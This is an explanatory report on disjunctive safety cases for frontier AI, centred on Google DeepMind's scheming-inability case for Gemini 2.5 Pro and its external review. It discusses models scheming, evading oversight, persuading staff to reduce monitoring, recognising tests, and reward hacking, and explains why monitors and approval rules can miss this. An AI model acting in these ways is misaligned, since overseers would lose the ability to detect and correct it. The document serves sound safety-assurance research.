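# Disjunctive safety cases: arguments in which any one of several safeguard assessments is enough

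## What a safety case is and where alternatives enter it

A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence for each of its claims, for regarding a system as safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment, and AI developers have begun to write them for their most capable models. In the usual form, the conclusion follows only if all of the claims in the argument are true. In a disjunctive safety case, the conclusion is meant to follow if at least one of several claims is true, for instance that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that the safeguards around it work. A safeguard here is any measure against harm that a model might otherwise cause, such as a filter, a monitor or a limit on access.

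In this report, a "disjunctive safety case" is a safety case whose conclusion depends on at least one disjunctive step, where any one of several claims is enough. An argument that needs all of its claims is conjunctive. In logic, "disjunction" means "or" and "conjunction" means "and". "Disjunctive safety case" is not an established term. The nearest phrase in print is "disjunctive argument", which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), apply to one step of a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use "disjunctive decompositions" in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, a summary of their method for building and checking safety cases.

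### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The method reached AI when Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote it into their safety policies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made it a research agenda in 2024.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives set out what "safe enough" means. In the paper's sketch of a case for an imaginary AI system, the objective is a ceiling on the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments form a hierarchy of claims which, if true, together imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence supports those claims and can include test results, expert consultation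 and reports from red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds. The sketched case covers a system that anyone with a free online account can use, and it allows for, among other things, one year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model. If changes go beyond what the case allows for, the developer has to prepare a new one. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it is safe.

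The scope of a safety case also determines whose system it covers. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robotics company that uses an AI coding agent to write code for robots that share a workspace with people. A safety case for the model alone could be at most a component of the company's own case, and they note that developers do not currently make such component cases available to customers.

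In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) draw the argument in a safety case as a tree of claims with evidence at the leaves. A claim is a statement about the system and its surroundings that is either true or false, and evidence is a record of an observation or experiment. Argument steps connect evidence to a claim, or several smaller claims to a larger one. In their example, which relies on software tests, the engineer concludes that the test process as a whole is sound from three subclaims: the means of judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the software that will actually run. A line of argument is a claim, together with its evidence, put forward as a reason for the safety conclusion.

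Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from one to the other. Take a building in which fire may break out in a storeroom and people escape by a stairwell. The passage between the two has two fire doors, one behind the other, and the owner claims that the first door withstands fire for thirty minutes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target:

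- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false. The same model of door burned through in ten minutes at another site.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The laboratory tested a thicker door.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. The door does hold for thirty minutes, but smoke can reach the stairwell through a ventilation duct.

Usage of "undercutting" varies a little. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to evidence that is too weak for its claim. In their *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), a case is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Doubts that nobody can resolve are recorded as knowingly accepted risks.

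There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. They add that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, while critics complain of a false sense of assurance.

### Four kinds of argument for AI systems

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the possible top-level claims of an AI safety case into four kinds. AISI's researchers have since built on their scheme.

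- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A red team works out strategies for causing harm and designs proxy tasks, tests that any system able to carry out those strategies ought to pass. The developer then shows that the system fails the tests even after extra training aimed at them.
- Control: the system might be able to cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted it, but the existing restrictions prevent one. The red team repeats the exercise with the restrictions in place, on the cautious assumption that some users and some copies of the model will pursue the most effective harmful strategy open to them.
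- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it behaves as intended across a wide variety of circumstances. The difficulty is that real use may differ from the tests, and that rare inputs may set off behaviour that no test sampled.
- Deference: AI advisers judge the system to be safe, and these advisers are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems grow more capable. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI used the first kind of argument for some severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, reasoning that models at the time lacked the necessary abilities. AISI added that much more capable models may need other kinds of argument.

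The four arguments are that the system is unable to do harm, that something stops it, that it behaves well, and that a credible adviser vouches for it. A disjunctive safety case starts from the thought that a developer who has one of these arguments might not need another. Yet each argument is itself a conjunction of conditions. The inability argument in the scheme of Clymer and colleagues fails if any one of its six conditions fails. These include that the extra training brings out the system's abilities, that the system stays incapable for the whole period of use, and that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people who would later look for them.

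### "And", "or" and De Morgan's laws

In logic, "or" is inclusive, so "A or B" is true when at least one of A and B is true. Let A stand for "the first fire door fails" and B for "the second fire door fails". Four situations are possible: both doors fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or neither fails.

| A | B | A and B | A or B | not A or not B | not A and not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
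| true | true | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true | true |

The column for "not A or not B" has the opposite value from "A and B" in every row. The column for "not A and not B" has the opposite value from "A or B". These two facts are De Morgan's laws, after the nineteenth-century British logician Augustus De Morgan:

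not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B)

Which law matters for the building depends on its layout, even if the doors and their test certificates are identical. If the doors are one behind the other, fire reaches the stairwell only if both fail, so one sound door is enough to prevent it. If the storeroom instead has two separate openings onto the stairwell, each with its own door, fire gets through if either door fails, so both must hold.

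The same reasoning applies to a model's abilities. If a model needs both ability A and ability B to cause severe harm, it can't cause that harm if it lacks either one. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro takes this form, with stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances) as the two abilities. If either ability alone is enough to cause severe harm, the model must lack both.

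If A alone is enough for harm, and so is B alone, a safe model must lack both. But a model that lacks both may still be unsafe, because some third ability might also lead to harm. To conclude that the model is safe, the developer needs the further premise that A and B are the only routes to harm. If every route to severe harm instead requires both A and B, blocking either one is enough to close them all. The difficulty is then in showing that every route requires both.

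In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby normally want the subclaims of a step joined by "and", and they recommend disjunctive steps mainly for refutation. De Morgan's laws also explain this advice. To refute "the first door holds and the second door holds", a critic has to establish only that one of them does not, so an "or" comes naturally. An "or" is harder to justify in a safety case, which has to rule out harm altogether.

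### Three places for an "or"

People who say that one safeguard or another is enough may be describing how the system works, how the argument for its safety is structured, or what a decision-maker will accept.

In the system, "or" means that either safeguard stops the harm. If a passage has two doors, fire that burns through one still has to get through the other. Engineers value this redundancy highly. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the rule from civil aviation that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. They also recommend that if engineers cannot vouch for a component with much confidence, another part of the system should make up for it, for example a separate and far more thoroughly verified checker that monitors the component while it runs.

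In the argument, "or" joins claims. The building's owner writes, "The stairwell is safe because the first door holds or the second door holds." This argument is disjunctive in the strict sense, and the owner has to show only that at least one of the two claims is true. A conjunctive argument for the same building would claim that both doors hold, so the owner would have more to prove.

Buhl and colleagues describe three stages in the use of a safety case: a developer produces it, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it. An approval rule turns the results of the examination into a decision, so an "or" in the rule joins test results. Suppose the fire inspector tests each door and issues a permit if either one passes. The owner's argument was about the doors, but the inspector's rule is about tests of the doors, and a door can pass a test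 and still fail in a fire (a mistaken pass).

Feakins and colleagues discuss a published example of an "or" at the point of approval. Bowen and colleagues had read the British Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards to mean that "safety evaluations only need to confirm a single compelling safety case". On that reading, a developer could argue from the model either without safeguards or with them, and then stop testing. Bowen and colleagues offered this as a reason to think safety cases insufficient. Feakins and colleagues reply that the reading is questionable and that the evaluation of a safety-critical system continues after release. They are probably right about safety engineering practice, but the disputed reading is still a useful illustration, because each of the two cases could be conjunctive throughout, with the only "or" in the rule for accepting them.

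An "or" among working safeguards adds protection, while an "or" among passed tests makes approval easier. A third working door in the passage gives the people on the stairs another barrier against fire. Adding a third test to a rule that accepts any pass gives the owner another chance of a permit but leaves the building unchanged. If none of the doors would hold in a real fire, the extra test can only affect whether an unsafe building gets a permit. How much risk this adds depends on how often the tests are wrong.

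An "or" can appear in one of these places without appearing in the others. A building might have only one fire door, which a laboratory tests in a furnace and an inspector checks by eye on site. If passing either check is enough to get the permit, the approval rule has an "or" even though the building has no spare door. Another building might have two doors along a passage, either of which would be enough to stop a fire. If the inspector requires both doors to pass, the approval rule has an "and" even though the building has an "or".

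It is easy to confuse the two, because "we have two doors, so one pass will do" sounds sensible. That reasoning holds if the doors are one behind the other and the tests are never wrong. If a test can mistakenly pass a door, the permit may depend on one door that does not work and another that nobody has shown to work.

### The linking premise

Even if at least one of the two doors holds, the stairwell is safe only if either door alone is enough to keep out fire and smoke. This condition is the linking premise, the statement that connects an argument's claims to its conclusion. In an AI safety case, the linking premise might be "any one of these safeguards is enough to prevent severe harm."

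Engineers have various names for the added statement that subclaims need in order to imply the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a "side claim" or "side condition". In their software testing example, the side claim is that the three subclaims cover all the threats to the soundness of the tests. They ask for separate evidence for this, much as an engineer would collect evidence that a list of hazards is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a "warrant clause" for the same purpose. In part of an argument that a model lacks the ability to assist cyberattacks, three subclaims about activities imply the claim above them only with the added statement that the activities follow one another in sequence and without delay.

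Every argument with more than one claim needs some link of this sort, but "or" asks more of it than "and" does. Write P and Q for the two claims. The linking premise of a disjunctive argument is:

if (P or Q), then safe

This is logically the same as:

(if P, then safe) and (if Q, then safe)

A disjunctive argument needs the premise "if (P or Q), then safe", which requires each claim to be enough by itself. A conjunctive argument needs only "if (P and Q), then safe", which can be true even when neither claim would be enough alone. An author who replaces "and" with "or" has to show only that at least one safeguard is sound, but has to prove more about the connection between the safeguards and the harm.

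Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from a tutorial by Holloway in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The son argues that Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. This argument is conjunctive, because it relies on all four claims together. Bloomfield and Rushby find the claims reasonable but ask whether they are sufficient, given what is known about the driving of young men. In a disjunctive version, any one of the claims would be enough, so the father would have to accept that Tim is a safe driver just because he meets the legal requirements.

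Few people would agree to that when it is stated plainly, but the same mistake is harder to notice in technical settings. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives an example of faulty reasoning in which a small drone is claimed to be safe because it has a collision avoidance system. Even if the system works perfectly, bad weather could still bring the drone down.

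No test of a single safeguard can establish the linking premise. A furnace test measures how long a door resists fire, but it doesn't show whether the door is behind or beside another door, or whether fire can bypass it through the duct in the ceiling. Someone has to study the plans and walk through the building to look for other routes. Likewise, tests of a filter on an AI model can measure how many harmful requests the filter blocks, but whether blocking them is enough to prevent severe harm depends on the other ways to reach the model, such as a stolen copy that runs without the filter.

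A disjunctive argument can fail even though every test result is correct if the linking premise is false. In the building with two separate openings, the first door passes its test and the second fails. The owner's claim that at least one door holds is true, but smoke still fills the stairwell through the second opening.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, while a case is being written, software should insert a side claim reading "something missing here" wherever the author has not yet justified the link, so that the gap stays visible until someone fills it. Some published cases leave such gaps unmarked. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list missing statements of this kind among the faults of Google DeepMind's case, and two of their objections are to its linking premise.

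## Google DeepMind's two-alternative argument and its external review

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rests on a disjunctive argument. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company argued in May 2025 that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing objectives that conflict with its developer's intentions. Six outside reviewers later examined the argument claim by claim, and one of their complaints was that it is disjunctive. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, appears on the website of the machine learning conference ICML.

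### The argument and its two abilities

Barrett and colleagues describe an argument with two parts. The first, the linking premise, is that a misaligned AI (one whose objectives differ from those its developer intended) needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth or lacks sufficient situational awareness.

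Stealth is the ability to circumvent oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself and one's environment to achieve some end. These definitions follow *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an overview of the tests that AI developers run, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. DeepMind's paper further divides situational awareness into knowing facts about language models and the settings in which people use them, using those facts, and seeking new information. The terms "top human-level" and "basic" are meant to specify how much of each ability a scheming model would need, but Barrett and colleagues object that the paper defines neither level precisely.

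DeepMind's authors base the high bar for stealth on an analogy with employees. They argue that oversight of staff has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would have to match those people at evading it. For situational awareness, they rely on what they describe as expert consensus that a misaligned AI needs at least a basic level of it to cause severe harm.

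Because of this analogy, the case is less purely an inability argument than Google DeepMind suggests. An inability argument should hold even for an unmonitored model, but here the model needs a high level of stealth only because people are watching, as in a control argument. Barrett and colleagues noticed this mixture on their first reading and also noted that a model needs no stealth where nobody monitors it effectively. So the premise could be true of Gemini 2.5 Pro in one department of the company but not in another, and tests of the model alone would not reveal where it holds.

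### The tests

DeepMind measured the two abilities with proxy tasks that stand in for the situations that concern it, namely sabotage of code, research and people's decisions. Barrett and colleagues count five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The Future of Life Institute counted only seven situational awareness tests in July 2025, possibly in an earlier version of the paper.

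The authors compare the model's performance with that of people on the stealth tests, and its pass rate with a threshold on the situational awareness tests. They write that the human results "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the stealth tests that require the most concealment, and it did not reliably show the behaviour that the awareness tests measure. But Barrett and colleagues cite DeepMind's own finding that current models, when tested on influencing human decisions, could do so undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

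Google DeepMind offers evidence that both abilities are missing, although its argument requires only one to be. If the stealth tests turned out to be misleading, the lack of situational awareness could still support the conclusion, provided that the premise about harm is true.

### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they examined its scope and logic, built their own model of the system, identified routes to severe harm, assessed the test results and wrote three counter-cases against the argument. They followed the Assurance 2.0 method and the "Declare" guidance, a handbook for the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation. Robin Bloomfield co-authored the method, the handbook and the review.

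The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of people who write their own safety cases.

The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. Version 3.0 of the company's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, appeared after the case and describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. The company released version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, according to its *frontier safety* page. If Phuong and colleagues were only sketching a method, many of the reviewers' complaints about missing documents matter much less, but their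 complaints about the logic still apply, because even a sketch of an argument should be a good argument.

Barrett and colleagues find the paper's evaluations thoughtful and commend the decision to make them public. They write that, compared with most public justifications for releasing an advanced model, the paper is "unusually explicit about its argument structure", its dependence on tests and some of its own weak points. They regard the gaps they found as typical of the field. Because the paper is so explicit, they could attach each doubt to a particular claim, which would not be possible with a general assurance that a model is safe.

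The reviewers list departures from the CAE rules, including undefined terms, unresolved defeaters, evidence with no explanation of why it supports the claim above it, and the use of a disjunctive argument. They report that the Declare guidance discourages disjunctive arguments because "in many cases both subclaims are needed to provide adequate confidence". They recommend a conjunctive argument instead.

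*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that in Assurance 2.0, a claim challenged by a defeater counts as unsupported until someone resolves the defeater. So does every claim above it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. A single good objection to the premise about harm would therefore leave the conclusion of Google DeepMind's case unsupported until someone resolved the objection.

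### Whether the "or" is at fault

Let H stand for "the model can cause severe harm", S for "it has top human-level stealth" and A for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument then runs:

1. If H, then (S and A). This is the premise about harm.
2. (not S) or (not A). This is the claim about the model.
3. not (S and A). This follows from line 2 by De Morgan's laws.
4. not H. This follows from lines 1 and 3.

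The argument is valid as long as S and A mean the same thing in both lines, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute line 1 or line 2. This is the kind of step Bloomfield and Rushby want throughout a finished case, where the subclaims entail the claim above them rather than merely suggest it.

The reason that the reviewers take from the Declare guidance concerns confidence rather than validity. An "or" can't be less probable than either of its parts:

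P(not S or not A) ≥ the larger of P(not S) and P(not A)

Someone who is 80 per cent sure that the model lacks stealth and 70 per cent sure that it lacks situational awareness must be at least 80 per cent sure that it lacks one or the other. So the "or" makes line 2 easier to believe. The guidance is a stronger objection to an author who names two alternatives and supports only one, but Phuong and colleagues support both.

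However, the "or" does nothing for line 1. The argument is sound only if lines 1 and 2 are both true, so confidence in it can never exceed confidence in line 1. Someone who gives line 1 even odds should give the argument no better than even odds, however many tests the model fails. (The model might still be safe for some other reason.)

Barrett and colleagues support their criticism of the "or" with two defeaters, D1.1-1 and D1.1-2. These challenge claim 1.1, the premise that harm requires both abilities. The table lists the four possible combinations of abilities and the reviewers' objection to each.

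| Top human-level stealth | Basic situational awareness | Severe harm, on DeepMind's premise | The reviewers' objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | possible | none |
| yes | no | impossible | D1.1-1: the model's input may supply the information it lacks |
| no | yes | impossible | D1.1-2: the model may win people over, or act openly with their support |
| no | no | impossible | an employee's mistake may give the model dangerous access |

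DeepMind's claim about the model rules out only the first row. The premise has to establish that the other three rows are safe, and the reviewers object to each of them. They are right that the argument has a gap, but it is in the premise.

### Harm with only one of the abilities

Defeater D1.1-1 concerns a model that has stealth but no situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues argue that it could still cause severe harm, because the relevant information may be in its context window, the text that the model receives as input. A related defeater adds leaked passwords and overly broad permissions, which would give the model access without it having to find a way in.

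How damaging this is depends on what "the model" means. If it means only the bare language model, the premise is false, because a model that lacks awareness can cause harm once its surroundings make up for the lack. If it means the whole deployed system, with its instructions, memory and tools, the premise survives, because a system whose instructions describe its situation does have situational awareness. But DeepMind's claim that awareness is missing is then poorly supported, because the company mainly tested the bare model. The reviewers sketched a typical deployed system with eleven components and judged that the tests examine only one, the language model.

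Mixing the two readings would damage the argument most. If line 1 is about the deployed system and line 2 is about the bare model, "situational awareness" means something different in each line and the conclusion does not follow. A clear definition of the system would prevent this, and the lack of one is among the reviewers' main complaints.

Defeater D1.1-2 concerns a model that has situational awareness but lacks stealth. Such a model could manipulate the laboratory's employees into reducing oversight, or cause harm openly because the people around it agree with what it is doing.

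The first possibility is a doubtful counter-example. If stealth is the ability to circumvent oversight, then a model that talks people out of overseeing it is arguably using stealth, and DeepMind's stealth tests include one for influence over decisions. The reviewers reply, in effect, that this test measures persuasion more than concealment. They see current models' success at swaying decisions as a reason to worry about models that are otherwise poor at hiding.

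The second possibility, harm with human support, involves no concealment, so it isn't scheming. It still counts against the conclusion in the paper's diagram, which is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", although most of the paper's text concerns severe harm via scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the diagram's wider wording on purpose, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

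The objection in the last row of the table also depends on the wider conclusion. The reviewers describe three scenarios in which an employee creates the danger by mistake: a badly isolated test environment, a coding assistant whose changes get too little scrutiny, and a security tool with excessive access. Stealth and situational awareness would help a model cause severe harm in these scenarios, but neither is necessary. The reviewers consider all three moderately plausible unless the company has further layers of security. A conjunctive argument that the model lacks both abilities would resolve the objections in the two middle rows but not this one.

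A third defeater, D1.1-3, is that a model's surroundings can provide part of each ability, for instance when software strings together individually harmless actions. The model itself would then need less stealth and less awareness than the premise assumes. This seems to me the most serious of the reviewers' objections to the premise, because it applies even to a narrow claim about scheming and does not depend on an extreme case, such as a model with no awareness.

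### The evidence for the premise

Barrett and colleagues also looked for real events that contradict the premise. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody behaved covertly in either case. A single change went through a privileged channel, and the ordinary controls did not stop it.

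The reviewers use these examples to challenge the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, which supports the premise. Only the CrowdStrike failure meets their own definition of severe harm, which is a single incident that causes at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. It is doubtful that even the CrowdStrike failure meets that description.

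Both events were also accidents, while the premise is about a model trying to cause harm. Taken literally, the claim about humans is false if the CrowdStrike failure counts as severe. A more charitable reading is that overseers can stop people who try to cause severe harm. The accidents still matter on this reading because they show that a destructive change can get past ordinary checks even when nobody has disguised it. A saboteur whose change looks like an honest mistake may therefore not need exceptional stealth, though two accidents can't show how often such a change would get through.

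DeepMind gives little positive evidence for the premise. In its diagram, it cites "threat modelling and examples" to support the claim about humans, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees. That analogy assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies will watch AI systems at least as closely as staff, and that the two are similar enough for the comparison to hold.

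The support for the other half of the premise is also weaker than the label "expert consensus" implies. DeepMind cites a 2022 report by Cotra and a 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues. According to the reviewers, Cotra's report supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but it doesn't establish how much. Ngo and colleagues also discuss failures that require no situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure its developers use to train it.

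### How strongly the tests support the claims

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. With C for the claim and E for the evidence, the comparison is the ratio

P(E given C) / P(E given not C)

Suppose that models without situational awareness fail a task 95 per cent of the time, and that models with it fail 80 per cent of the time because they handle the tools badly. The ratio of these failure rates is about 1.19, so a failure would raise the probability that a model lacks situational awareness from 50 to only 54 per cent. If aware models failed just 20 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 4.75 and the probability would rise to 83 per cent.

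Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers of this kind, because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They used verbal grades instead:

| Claim | Grade for stealth | Grade for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does poorly on the tests | moderate | moderate |
| The tests capture the ability that matters | moderate | weak |
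| The model lacks the ability that matters | weak | weak |

The grades fall because poor results have several possible explanations. A model may fail a long task because it plans badly or gives up early, and the deployed system may have abilities that the bare model does not show. Nine of the eleven awareness tests are also variations on one pattern, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. They find that two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support. They rate two others inconsistently, calling them weak evidence for DeepMind's claim in one appendix and weak evidence against it in another.

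These grades are the judgement of the two team members who did the exercise. They found the process valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". The reviewers also start from a demanding view of what tests can establish. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, hold that testing is not enough and that engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties they require. By that standard, any inability argument that relies mainly on tests would fall short, whether or not it is disjunctive.

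Even so, the difference between the grades is hard to dismiss. DeepMind's claim requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, but it must lack that ability in real use, and the reviewers find only weak support for this with either ability. More failures by the model on the same kinds of task would do little to strengthen that support.

### The doubts that Google DeepMind had already raised

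Barrett and colleagues list twenty defeaters and credit Google DeepMind with having named ten of them. Five of those ten concern oversight:

- A model might have some other superhuman ability, for example in coding, that lets it cause harm without alerting anyone.
- It might act too fast for people to intervene.
- It might have more opportunities to cause harm than a human employee, and so need less stealth.
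- Oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of staff, especially if people have to review large volumes of code.
- Economic pressure might lead the developer to cut back on oversight.

The other five concern the tests. The tasks in either set may be too hard or too specific, and the human comparisons are few and noisy. Either set of results may also understate what a model can do, for instance because the model recognised that it was being tested or because better software around it would improve its performance.

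DeepMind had therefore conceded much of the case against the high bar for stealth before the external review. The reviewers added the two defeaters about harm with only one ability, and the point that a model's surroundings can supply part of what it lacks.

Google DeepMind said the defeaters it had identified were important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers interpreted this as a decision to accept the remaining risks, and objected that the company had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

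The expectation has some basis in the company's policy, which sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk. The margin is meant to be wide enough that if one model stays under the alert threshold, models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 did not reach an alert threshold. The margin is a sensible precaution if abilities grow at a predictable rate and the tests measure them properly.

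Barrett and colleagues doubt that the margin is enough, because the case relies on models lacking abilities that developers are working to improve. A more useful assistant needs to understand its situation, and it can use planning and an understanding of other people's beliefs for ordinary work as well as for deception. DeepMind limited the case to "immediate successors" within four months. Counted from May 2025, that period ended in September 2025, and the reviewers found no measurable condition that would show when the case had stopped being valid.

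## How one mistaken pass approves an unsafe system

A decision-maker who accepts any one of several claims as sufficient, as Google DeepMind's argument allows, may be relying on a mistaken assessment. How likely this is depends on both the approval rule and the assessments.

### Error rates under three approval rules

Suppose a system is unsafe and its developer submits n assessments of it. Assessment i passes the system by mistake with probability a_i. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that one mistaken pass makes another neither more nor less likely. (Real assessments often share a flaw, which changes the figures below.)

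If any pass is enough, the decision-maker turns the system down only when every assessment correctly fails it. Assessment i does so with probability 1 − a_i, so:

P(unsafe system approved, any pass) = 1 − (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2) … (1 − a_n)

If every assessment has to pass, all n must be wrong at once:

P(unsafe system approved, all pass) = a_1 × a_2 × … × a_n

If three independent assessments each pass an unsafe system 10 per cent of the time, the any-pass rule approves it with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent, and the all-pass rule with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. A rule that requires two passes out of three approves it if exactly two assessments are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are. The probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent.

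With five such assessments the any-pass rate rises to 41 per cent, and with ten to 65 per cent. A developer who adds assessments to learn more about the system therefore makes the rule more lenient each time. Poor assessments raise the rate most. If the three mistaken-pass rates are 2, 5 and 20 per cent, the any-pass rule approves an unsafe system 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent without the worst assessment.

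Stricter rules also reject more safe systems, because assessments can fail a safe system by mistake. Suppose three inspectors examine the same fire door, and each wrongly fails a sound door 10 per cent of the time. The any-pass rule then rejects a sound door 0.1 per cent of the time, the two-out-of-three rule 2.8 per cent and the all-pass rule 27.1 per cent. These are the same rates as above, in reverse order.

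The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. If one door in ten is unsound, the any-pass rule and the two-out-of-three rule do equally well when approving an unsound door is as bad as rejecting a sound one. If approving an unsound door is worse, two out of three is better than any-pass. The all-pass rule becomes the best of the three once approving an unsound door is more than 81 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. That ratio would be too high for a spam filter, but not for a system that might kill thousands of people.

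The assessments in a disjunctive safety case usually examine different claims, so the all-pass rule rejects far more safe systems than it would if they all examined the same claim. For example, a model may have a dangerous ability and still be safe because its safeguards work. The table gives the chance of approval when any one of three claims is enough for safety and each assessment is right 90 per cent of the time.

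| Number of true claims | System | Any pass | Two of three | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | unsafe | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| one | safe | 91.9% | 17.2% | 0.9% |
| two | safe | 99.1% | 82.8% | 8.1% |
| three | safe | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

The any-pass rule approves more than a quarter of the unsafe systems, as the top row shows. Under the all-pass rule, however, a system that is safe for only one reason has less than a 1 per cent chance of approval. This is a good argument for accepting alternatives, because a regulator who makes a developer prove both that a model is harmless and that its safeguards would contain a harmful one is asking for more than safety requires.

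### What "approved" leaves out

An approval rule reduces several results to one word. To see how much gets lost, take three unrelated claims, each 50 per cent likely to be true before testing, any one of which would make the system safe. The tests are again right 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a pass raises the probability of a claim to

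0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and a fail lowers it to 0.1. The system is unsafe if no claim is true, and the chance of that depends on the whole set of results:

| Results | Chance that no claim is true |
|---|---|
| no tests yet | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% |
| three passes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% |
| two passes, one fail | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9% |
| one pass, two fails | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1% |
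| one pass, two claims untested | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% |

The any-pass rule approves the system in each of the last four rows, although the risk in one of them is 81 times the risk in another. With one pass and two fails, testing only lowers the risk from 12.5 to 8.1 per cent. The risk also depends on how plausible the claims were before testing. If each was only 20 per cent likely to be true, three passes leave a risk of 2.9 per cent, and one pass with two fails leaves 29 per cent.

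The last two rows matter most to a reviewer. One developer tests a single claim, gets a pass and stops. Another tests all three and gets one pass. Both can submit the same document reporting one pass, but the second developer's system is about three times as likely to be unsafe. The reviewer can tell the two cases apart only if they know which other tests each developer ran. An any-pass rule also gives developers a reason to stop at the first pass, since a further test can't help them and a failure might embarrass them.

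A graded verdict preserves more information than a pass or fail. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic grades the parts of its argument about misalignment separately. It considers its models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice "very unlikely". If such misalignment does exist, the company rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These grades show that the argument relies more on the absence of misalignment than on the measures that would contain it.

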